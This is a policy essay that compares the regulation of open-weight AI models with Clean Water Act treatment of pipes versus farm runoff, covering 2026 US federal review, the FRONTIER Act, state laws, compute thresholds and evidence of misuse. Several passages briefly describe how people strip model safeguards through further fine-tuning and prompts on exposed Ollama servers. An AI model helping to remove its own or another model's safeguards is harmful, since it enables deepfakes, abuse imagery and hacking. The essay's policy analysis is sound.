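# Governing Widespread Use of Open-Weight AI Models When Only Large Developers Can Be Licensed

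## What does licensing large AI developers leave uncovered?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a service. Most plans for overseeing powerful AI focus on the few companies rich enough to train the most capable models. Those companies are easy to find, and a government can examine their products before release. But an open-weight model may have thousands of users, and examining its developer does not cover any of them.

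Several kinds of actor stand between a model's training and its effects. The developer is the organization that trains the original model. A modifier trains a released model further or otherwise alters it. A deployer runs a model, for its own use or to serve others, and a small company is often modifier and deployer at once. Intermediaries are the firms in between: repositories such as Hugging Face, where people post and download weights, cloud providers that rent out computers, inference services that run models for a fee, and payment companies. Safeguards are training or added software meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Licensing means any rule or practice under which a developer needs official approval to build or release a model. (The copyright licenses that come with most downloads are a different thing.)

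When a customer uses a closed model to write malicious software, every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can log the request, screen it with a second program, suspend the account, retrain the model to refuse such requests, or switch the model off. Once someone downloads a model's weights, they can run it elsewhere, and the developer can no longer log or screen their requests. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and removing the file from a repository does not affect copies already downloaded. The weights retain any training that taught the model to refuse, but someone can weaken or remove those refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies, and the developer may never find out.

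Water regulators have long faced a similar division. A point source is a single identifiable outlet, such as a factory's pipe, while nonpoint source pollution comes from many scattered places, such as fields where rain washes fertilizer into a river. An inspector can take samples at the end of a pipe, but fields have no single outlet to sample, and once the fertilizer is downstream it is hard to tell whose it was. The US Clean Water Act required permits for the pipes and left out most farm runoff. A closed model is like the factory because all its output goes through one company's service. An open-weight model used by many people is like the fields, and licensing its developer is a little like requiring a permit for the fertilizer plant's own pipe, which doesn't cover runoff from the farms that use the fertilizer.

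### Federal review in 2026

No US statute requires a license to train or release an AI model. As of December 2026, the federal government instead has an executive order, one striking use of export controls, and a review framework that the White House has not made public.

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework*, this led the administration to consider for the first time a government review of the most capable systems before release. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities.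 The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that this part does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Under another clause, the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The clause covers users of all models, including open-weight ones, but only after they have committed a crime.

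Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to another Anthropic model, Fable. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access for people who are not US citizens, but in practice the public lost access to both models. The ban on Fable had ended by early August.

The government could get the two models withdrawn because they were closed, and Anthropic controlled the service through which people used them. If the same directive had been issued for an open-weight model a month after release, it could have stopped the developer from posting more copies, but those already downloaded would have kept running.

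In early August the administration finished the review framework that the June order had called for. The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing, and that open models from US companies such as Nvidia would be exempt. By that description, foreign models would not be covered either. These reports agree, but they rely on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check them against the framework's text. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the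 same on October 13 and listed which models the framework covers among the things still unclear.

The exemption has some logic. Open models do not yet match the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, so a test for state-of-the-art hacking ability would catch few of them today. The administration also worries about losing ground to China, whose developers are active in open models. But the first reason weakens with time. If an open model next year reaches the level at which Mythos alarmed the White House, it will be just as useful to hackers, even if closed models have improved further by then.

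Critics think this amounts to licensing. Conner, a vice president at a liberal think tank, also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the administration's steps together amount to a license, though no single step does. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The paper argues that a company that has just watched a competitor lose two products will treat a government request as an order.

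The case for calling the order "voluntary" rests on its text, which offers developers a process they "would be able to" use, sets no penalty for declining, and expressly disclaims licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes a middle position, calling the order voluntary in form while stressing how extensive a review process it creates. That seems right as a description of the law. In practice, industry executives told Ramkumar, skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterward. The GPT-5.6 launch looks like licensing, if a practice can count as licensing.

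The dispute matters less for open-weight models, because both critics and defenders describe a system that deals with closed models. They disagree about how hard the government presses on perhaps three companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria narrowly. Officials did draw them narrowly, according to the reported terms.

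### Thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a more detailed scheme, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is among its five original cosponsors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies first by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, however small its revenue. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department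 within 72 hours.

Money determines the two higher tiers, counted over the preceding 36 months and including affiliates:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a government-licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate.

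Registration is fairly close to a license, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. But the registration provisions give officials no power to reject a complete filing. The bill provides licenses only for the verifiers.

The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights has to report on the risks when it does so. The bill covers much less after the release. Its emergency power, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can use this power only against frontier developers. The summary adds that no federal actor may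 restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route, which appears to rule out an emergency order against someone who only holds a copy.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the bill further by requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a thousand deployers each help defraud one person of $10,000, the losses total $10 million and don't come from a single incident. The bill leaves harm that accumulates from many small sources, as farm runoff does, to other law.

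Three states have passed laws much like the lower tiers of the federal bill. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to use similar figures. Illinois lawmakers passed S.B. 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It also targets the largest models, and by July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors listed it among existing state statutes. CSIS says it is the only one of the three that requires outside evaluation. Comparing such measures, CSIS finds that US bills usually combine a high compute threshold with a test of revenue or training cost.

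California's and New York's laws put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have covered compute providers, and it would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and copies and modified versions of them. Industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has a shutdown provision.

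The federal bill would displace much of this state legislation by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. But the Office of Rep. Trahan notes that the bill preserves state rules on deployers and users, so states could still regulate the people who run open-weight models.

None of this is close to passing. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that on September 16 Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a committee vote on the bipartisan AI proposal and said it might not come until the following year. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that even the AI bills that had cleared committee were still waiting for a full House vote. The November elections may improve the odds. In *What the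 Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

### Four actors under the same rules

Four hypothetical companies illustrate what licensing covers. Lab A is a US company with a closed model that ranks among the best at hacking. Over three years it has taken in $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI. Lab B, also American, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posted the weights for anyone to download. Over three years it has earned $100 million a year and spent a total of $2 billion on AI. Lab C is a foreign company that has posted the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. Firm D has five employees. It downloads Lab B's model, trains it not to refuse requests, and sells access through a website hosted on rented computers.

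| | August framework, as reported | California S.B. 53 | FRONTIER Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A (closed, US) | Voluntary testing before release | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The same, plus registration, annual audit and a licensed verifier |
| Lab B (open-weight, US) | Exempt | Transparency reports, incident reports | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration, annual audit |
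| Lab C (open-weight, foreign) | Outside | Nothing | Nothing |
| Firm D (modifier and deployer) | Outside | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The schemes differ most in how they treat Lab B. It is exempt from federal review because it publishes its weights, and from California's heavier duties because its annual revenue is below $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the large tier, since $300 million over three years is well above $50 million. A lab that gives away its main product tends to have low revenue for the amount it spends, so a high revenue threshold favors developers whose models nobody can withdraw once released.

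Lab C has no obligations because its model is too small. If its next model passed 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act would cover it, because the bill applies to any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce. But the penalty of up to $1 million a day would be hard to collect from a company with no American office or assets, and American users would have the weights whether or not the company paid.

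The "probably" beside Firm D reflects an ambiguity in the U.S. House of Representatives text, which counts the operations in the original training run together with those in later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that Firm D's altered model is itself a frontier model, because the total behind it exceeds 10^26, and that Firm D is its developer. Its five people would then owe a transparency report for the altered model and 72-hour notice of safety incidents, because the lowest tier has no revenue floor to exempt them. The text could also mean that a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute, and Firm D used a tiny fraction of it. The second reading is more natural and fits the sponsors' stated purpose. Representative Franklin told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the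 field. California's statute has nearly the same wording and so the same ambiguity. The European Union expressly gives modifiers their own duties.

Suppose Lab B's model turns out to be dangerous and the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order. Lab B takes down the file and stops using the model, but Firm D's website stays up. General law still applies to Firm D, and prosecutors can charge any customer who uses the service to break into a computer, but the rules written for frontier AI impose no further requirements on Firm D or its customers.

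### How small models weaken a compute threshold

A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate their compute before training starts, so everyone knows in advance who is covered. It also spares universities and small firms the paperwork. But compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter and each token, where parameters are the individual weights that the model uses and tokens are the fragments of text on which it trains:

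operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Many people at the time ranked it near the best available models. By the rule, its training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about one thirtieth of the threshold.

Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. A second developer could then match the first regulated model without needing a license.

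Distillation shortens the wait by letting a developer train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student picks up much of what the teacher learned, at far less expense. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's output takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts later training that a developer applies to an existing model, but a student is a new model, and nothing in the definition adds the teacher's training to the student's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own training cost more than $5 million, but a small student can cost less than that.

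Defenders of the threshold reasonably argue that monitoring the largest models gives some warning of new dangers. A small model trained to imitate a larger one is usually less capable, and the newest dangers should appear first in the largest models, before the same abilities reach models that anyone can run. This is a good reason to keep the threshold for large developers, but the value of the warning depends on what people do with it, and it doesn't help with the small models once they arrive.

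Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and account for gains in efficiency, but it could only raise them. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the natural correction is to lower them. European rules start from a lower compute threshold and, as CSIS notes, allow regulators to designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk. A similar power could bring Lab C's model under regulation despite its size. But the duties would still fall on Lab C, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

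## What happened when water law licensed pipes but not farms?

The US Clean Water Act has licensed pipes but not farms since 1972. Pollution from pipes has fallen, but many rivers and lakes have stayed dirty because runoff continued.

### How the permits work

Before 1972, federal law relied on standards for how clean each river should be and gave little direction on how to meet them. If a river with twenty factories on it was too dirty, regulators had to work out which factory to blame. *Pronsolino v. Nastri* (Berzon, 2002), an appeals court decision about runoff, describes how Congress shifted in 1972 from focusing on the effects of pollution to focusing on causes that technology could prevent.

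In *P.C.F.F.A. v. Nickels*, a later decision of the same court, Sanchez summarizes the Act as generally forbidding anyone to discharge pollutants from a point source into the nation's waters without a permit. A factory that discharges waste into a river through a pipe without a permit breaks the law even if nobody can show that the waste harmed the river.

The permit limits how much of each pollutant the factory may discharge. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the basic limits by what a given type of plant can achieve with good equipment, and every plant of that type has to do about as well, whether its river is clean or filthy. Most industrial plants had to meet the standard of "best practicable control technology", according to Berzon, with a stricter standard for toxic pollutants, while public sewage plants had to add a second stage of treatment. If a river is still too dirty,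 regulators can tighten the permits further. Permit holders also sample their own discharge and report the results, so regulators usually know who is over the limit.

### Why Congress left out farms

The official GPO text of the statute defines a point source as "any discernible, confined and discrete conveyance". Its examples include pipes, ditches, wells, boats and concentrated animal feeding operations, which are large livestock facilities. Rain running off an open field doesn't fit the definition. But irrigation water often leaves a farm through a ditch, and many fields drain through buried pipes called tile drains, so a good deal of farm pollution comes through a discrete conveyance.

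In 1977 Congress exempted irrigation return flows from federal water pollution permits, reversing a court decision that would have required them, according to the EPA. It added an exclusion for agricultural stormwater in 1987, according to amendment notes reprinted on CustomsMobile. The Federal Judicial Center notes that this second exclusion covers tile drains. A farm can therefore send fertilizer into a river through a pipe without a federal permit, while a factory with a similar pipe needs one. The limits of the exclusions are still in dispute. A 2026 petition to the Supreme Court, *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. Nickels*, concerns irrigation water that mixes with pollutants from other sources before it reaches a river.

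There were practical reasons to leave farms out. A field has no outlet to sample, the amount of pollution that washes off it depends on the weather, and the country has around two million farms. EPA also had a small staff for a very large job. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's principal author, said the agency should prioritize permits for pipes over work on water quality standards if it could not do both.

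Another reason was federalism. To reduce runoff, a regulator has to tell landowners how to plow, graze or log, but states have traditionally controlled land use. In the Act, Congress promised to protect the states' primary role in planning land use.

Practical difficulty and federalism don't fully explain the exclusions, since an inspector can sample a drainpipe on a farm as easily as one at a factory. Politics must account for some of it. Congress stepped in to protect farms in 1977, after a court had ruled against them, and again in 2000, when EPA issued a rule that would have required state plans for polluted waters to list specific actions against runoff and show that someone would carry them out. Congress barred EPA from spending money on the rule, and EPA later withdrew it, according to *Clean Water Act* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal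 programs for Congress. The rule contained dozens of other changes, so it is hard to say which provisions Congress objected to.

Nonpoint sources got planning and grants instead of permits. Section 208 of the Act pays for regional plans that must deal with runoff "to the extent feasible". Section 319, which Congress added in 1987, gives states money to persuade landowners to take steps such as fencing cattle out of streams or planting strips of grass that absorb fertilizer. Some members of Congress called this voluntary approach a starting point, to be changed if it did not work well enough. The grants averaged about $150 million a year up to 2013, or roughly $4,500 a year for each of the more than 33,000 water bodies that GAO counted with runoff as their main problem.

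### A pollution budget in numbers

The Act also requires states to draw up a pollution budget, known as a total maximum daily load, for each water body that stays too dirty after the basic limits on pipes. The budget is the largest amount of a pollutant that the water can take in and still meet its standard. The state divides this amount between point and nonpoint sources and leaves a margin for error:

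budget = share for pipes + share for runoff + margin of safety

States and EPA largely neglected this duty until environmental groups sued them. GAO counts 122 budgets by 1996 and more than 49,000 by 2012.

One of GAO's examples is a California water body with too much nitrogen. The state allowed point sources 5.5 pounds a day and nonpoint sources 8.5 pounds, 14 in total. At the time, the nonpoint sources were adding about 84 pounds a day. The table compares some possible outcomes, leaving out the margin of safety.

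| | Pipes (pounds per day) | Runoff (pounds per day) | Total | Total compared with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets the budget | 5.5 | 8.5 | 14 | Equal |
| Pipes comply, runoff stays the same | 5.5 | 84 | 89.5 | 6.4 times |
| Pipes comply, runoff falls by half | 5.5 | 42 | 47.5 | 3.4 times |
| Every pipe closes, runoff stays the same | 0 | 84 | 84 | 6 times |

The state can enforce the 5.5 pounds by writing it into permits. If there are three plants, it might allow them 2.5, 2 and 1 pounds, and any plant that exceeds its limit faces penalties. The 8.5 pounds is a combined figure for all the nonpoint sources, which would have to cut their nitrogen by 90 percent to meet it. No individual farm has a limit, so a farmer who does nothing breaks no federal rule. Even an expensive effort by one farmer may not improve the water if the neighbors do nothing.

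### What federal regulators may do about runoff

The Garcia River in northern California is polluted only by nonpoint sources, mainly sediment runoff from logging land and dirt roads. In 1998 EPA set a budget for the river of 552 tons of sediment per square mile per year, 60 percent below past levels. Betty and Guido Pronsolino, who owned about 800 acres of forest nearby, argued that EPA had no authority to set a budget for a river without point sources. Judge Berzon ruled that EPA had the authority, but explained that the budget could do little by itself. The budget divided the sediment among broad categories, such as erosion from road surfaces, and set no limit for any particular piece of land. California decided whether and how to carry it out, and risked only its federal grant money if it did nothing.

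The budget was still expensive for the Pronsolinos. California already required a permit to harvest timber, and it added conditions to theirs in order to meet the budget. Their forester estimated that one of these, a restriction on cutting large trees, would cost them $750,000. Another landowner's forester put the cost of similar conditions at $10.6 million. So a federal budget can bind a nonpoint source if the state already licenses the activity, but ordinary farming usually needs no such license.

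The Chesapeake Bay, on the Atlantic coast, was a much larger test. It takes in water from 64,000 square miles of land in six states and the District of Columbia, and by 2010, 62 percent of it had too little oxygen to support aquatic life. That year EPA set limits on nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment for 92 segments of the Bay. It divided the limits among individual pipes and whole sectors such as agriculture, and required the states to give "reasonable assurance" that their plans would work. The states were to complete 60 percent of the planned actions by 2017 and the rest by 2025.

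Farm groups and home builders sued EPA, arguing that a "total maximum daily load" could only be a single number, with no division among sources and no dates. Ambro (2015), in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*, sided with EPA on all these points. In February 2016, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the case history in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*.

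EPA had won, but it still couldn't order a farmer to do anything. Its main leverage was over sources that already had federal permits. West Virginia, for example, had not given convincing assurance about its farms, so EPA said it would demand deeper cuts from the state's point sources if the farms fell short. EPA could also withhold grants. Several associations of municipal sewage agencies joined the case on EPA's side, probably because sewage plants might have to make up the difference if farms did not do their share.

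Requiring permit holders to make up for other people's pollution puts pressure on a state, but it can only clean the water if permit holders cause enough of the pollution. In the California example, closing every pipe would still leave six times the acceptable amount of nitrogen.

Both courts gave weight to EPA's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended the strongest form of that deference in 2024. It did not reopen earlier decisions, but EPA would probably find it harder to defend a bolder reading today.

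### What happened to the water

Keiser and Shapiro (2019), in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, collected 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites and found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. To see how much the Act contributed, they compared the water upstream and downstream of city sewage plants before and after the plants received grants under the Act, and found that the grants caused some of the improvement.

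The grants were also expensive, accounting for $650 billion of spending. Keiser and Shapiro estimate that making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million. Homes near the cleaner water gained less in value than the grants cost, although home prices don't reflect some benefits, such as those to visitors. In all, government and industry have spent more than $1 trillion on water pollution since 1972, and over half of the country's river and stream miles still violate standards. The study is good evidence that treating sewage works, but weaker evidence about permits, because it measured the effect of grants.

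GAO compared pipes (point sources) and runoff (nonpoint sources) more directly. It took a random sample of 191 pollution budgets, all at least five years old, and asked the responsible state officials about the results. They answered for 177. The officials didn't know the outcome for 36 percent of the targets for pipes and 48 percent of those for runoff. Where they did know, 83 percent of the targets for pipes had been met, compared with 20 percent of those for runoff. Counting the unknown cases, officials could confirm success for about 53 percent of the targets for pipes and 10 percent of those for runoff.

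That is a big difference, but permits may not explain all of it. Discharge from a pipe is easier to measure and treat than runoff from a field. Some of the targets for pipes were also easy to meet. In 2009 EPA looked at 399 such targets and found that 68 percent were consistent with limits already in the permits.

As of August 2013, 53 percent of assessed river miles and 67 percent of assessed lake acres failed to meet standards. EPA estimated that, at past rates of funding and restoration, restoring all the waters impaired by runoff would take more than 1,000 years. Stricter permits for pipes would do little to speed this up. According to EPA figures in Alsup (2000), *Pronsolino v. Marcus*, the lower court's decision in the Garcia River case, 54 percent of California's substandard waters had only nonpoint pollution and another 45 percent had both nonpoint pollution and pollution from pipes,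 which leaves about 1 percent polluted only by pipes.

Farm runoff also does damage far downstream. The Mississippi carries nitrogen and phosphorus from the Midwest to the Gulf of Mexico, where they feed algae. When the algae die, their decomposition uses up the oxygen near the seafloor, and fish and shrimp have to leave. State and federal agencies want to shrink this low-oxygen zone to a five-year average of less than 1,900 square miles by 2035. The average is now 3,745 square miles, almost twice the goal. MarineLink's *Gulf Hypoxic Zone Found to Be Smaller Than Expected* (2026) reports a zone of 1,332 square miles in July 2026, the second smallest in 40 years of measurements, but a tropical storm had churned up the water just before the survey. Scientists had predicted 7,027 square miles.

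In June, EPA reported that nitrogen in the Mississippi had fallen enough to meet the 2025 target, and it gave state programs some of the credit. If EPA is right, a mostly voluntary approach can help reduce nitrogen, although rainfall also affects how much the river carries.

### Did farmers do too little, or did the measures not work?

Runoff can stay high because farmers don't adopt the recommended measures, or because the measures work less well than planners expected. It matters which, because requiring every farmer to plant grass along the streams will not help much if the grass doesn't stop the fertilizer.

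Most of GAO's evidence points to low adoption. State officials said that runoff targets failed mainly because landowners had taken few or none of the planned measures. Landowners had done everything necessary under only 1 percent of the budgets, and half or less under 79 percent. Funding was adequate for 14 percent of the budgets. When 67 officials described the obstacles in their own words, 46 mentioned difficulty getting landowners and others to take part, including the lack of any authority to make them, and 42 mentioned funding. One official reported that nobody had carried out any measures in the ten years since EPA approved the budget. Legal authority is not always enough. Pennsylvania has long required farms to have erosion control plans, but officials there told GAO that the state had never enforced the law.

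Some of the plans might have failed even if everyone had followed them. GAO asked three water experts to review 25 of them, and for 17 they found no good evidence that fixing the identified problem would restore the water. One plan dealt with acid in the streams of a Maryland mining area. The experts thought it could fix the acid and still leave the streams in poor condition, because mining had probably damaged the stream beds too.

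Regulators often lack the information to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The Department of Agriculture pays for many conservation projects on farms, but a 2008 law prevents it from telling EPA where they are. The department's published figures cover areas averaging 10,000 square miles, while EPA needs to know what happened along a particular stream. If a stream stays dirty, EPA may not know whether the farmers beside it did nothing or followed the plan's recommendations and they didn't work.

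The Chesapeake program had both problems. In 2023 its scientific advisers concluded that existing programs were not getting farmers to do enough, and that the measures farmers did adopt seemed to reduce pollution less than the program's models had predicted. Delay may explain part of the difference, since nitrogen can spend years or decades in groundwater before it reaches the Bay. The states missed the 2025 deadline, and in December 2025 the program's leaders approved a revised agreement with a target date of 2040.

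In 2026 the Bay's low-oxygen zone was among the smallest since records began in 1985. Both its peak size and its severity over the season were in the lowest tenth of all years, according to William & Mary's *Chesapeake Bay’s 2026 dead zone among smallest on record* (2026). Marjorie Friedrichs, a marine scientist at the university, attributed this partly to low river flows in winter and spring and said that continuing nutrient cuts had probably helped. The headline of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Drought Contributes to Smaller Chesapeake Bay Dead Zone* (2026) also points to the dry weather. Less rain means less runoff even if no farmer has changed anything, so it will take several wetter years to show how much the cleanup contributed.

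## How closely does harm from open-weight models resemble farm runoff?

Water regulators know roughly how many farms there are, and they can measure the nitrogen in a river even when they can't tell which farms it came from. Nobody knows even roughly how many people run open-weight models, because they don't have to register, and no instrument measures the total harm the models do. Researchers have made several counts, all with large gaps.

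### Who runs open-weight models?

Hugging Face offered more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, gets more than 3 million downloads a month from the site. It also reports that people have further trained thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

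Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. A company's servers may download the same file every time they start, which inflates the count, while a single download can supply a website with thousands of customers. Removing a model's safeguards does not prove bad intent either, since novelists and security researchers also run into refusals.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported on 293 days of scanning the internet for computers that use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. They found about 175,000 internet addresses in 130 countries where a stranger could send requests to a model. Nearly half offered models that could also operate other software, and at least 201 used prompts meant to strip out safeguards. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan missed everyone who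 hadn't changed that setting. It may also have counted some computers more than once, because addresses change.

The best open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so many people use them through inference services, which run the models on their own computers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such service, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's own service for programmers had handled at the end of March. This use is less scattered than farm runoff because it passes through a few companies' computers.

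### What harm have researchers found?

The best evidence concerns fake sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the public descriptions of image models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing such models, and found almost 35,000 altered models that each imitated a real person. About 96 percent of these people were women, ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each, so a fairly small number of people who altered models supplied a much larger number of users.

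Most people who modified models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file. It takes as few as 20 pictures of someone and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The study counted models and downloads, so it can't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, although many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use. It also missed models that people share privately.

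The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to remove it, counts the images themselves. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-made images and videos to show realistic abuse. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. In October 2026, the IWF said it had found more AI-made images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025.

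These counts depend heavily on where analysts look. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that in 2023 they found over 20,000 suspected AI-made images on one dark web forum in a single month, and judged 27 percent of the images they assessed to be illegal under UK law. One busy forum can therefore add more to the count than a year of ordinary reports. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so the number of images also differs from the number of victims. AI-made material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the charity handles.

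IWF's totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, but other evidence points to open ones. TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images* reports that in 2023 offenders on the dark web mostly agreed on one open-source image generator and told each other to run it on their own machines. Casper and colleagues say that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. Analysts also found a model, free for anyone to download, that was trained to produce new images of one known victim, according to IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak*.

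Children report some of the harm directly. Report Remove, a British service, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked sexual images of them, against 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

Fraud and hacking are harder to count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found many documented cases of AI-made content in scams, fraud and blackmail but limited data on how common or severe they are. The known cases also disproportionately involve closed models, because their developers can read the logs. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its closed model Claude to steal data from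 at least 17 organizations and extort them.

Investigators can sometimes work out which model a criminal service uses. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots called WormGPT, a brand name used in criminal forums. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on Grok, a closed one.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI takes a new open model, finds the closed model that scored about the same, and counts the months between the two releases.

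AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require a specialist with ten years of experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from November 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated network. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its results probably underestimate them a little.

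Other measurements agree fairly well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of a closed model from February. Barry's later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3, the next version.

The newest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It reports that an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matches a closed Anthropic model on three new simulated networks with better security. Moonshot released the weights in November, five months after the closed model came out in June. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same while open models have become more capable.

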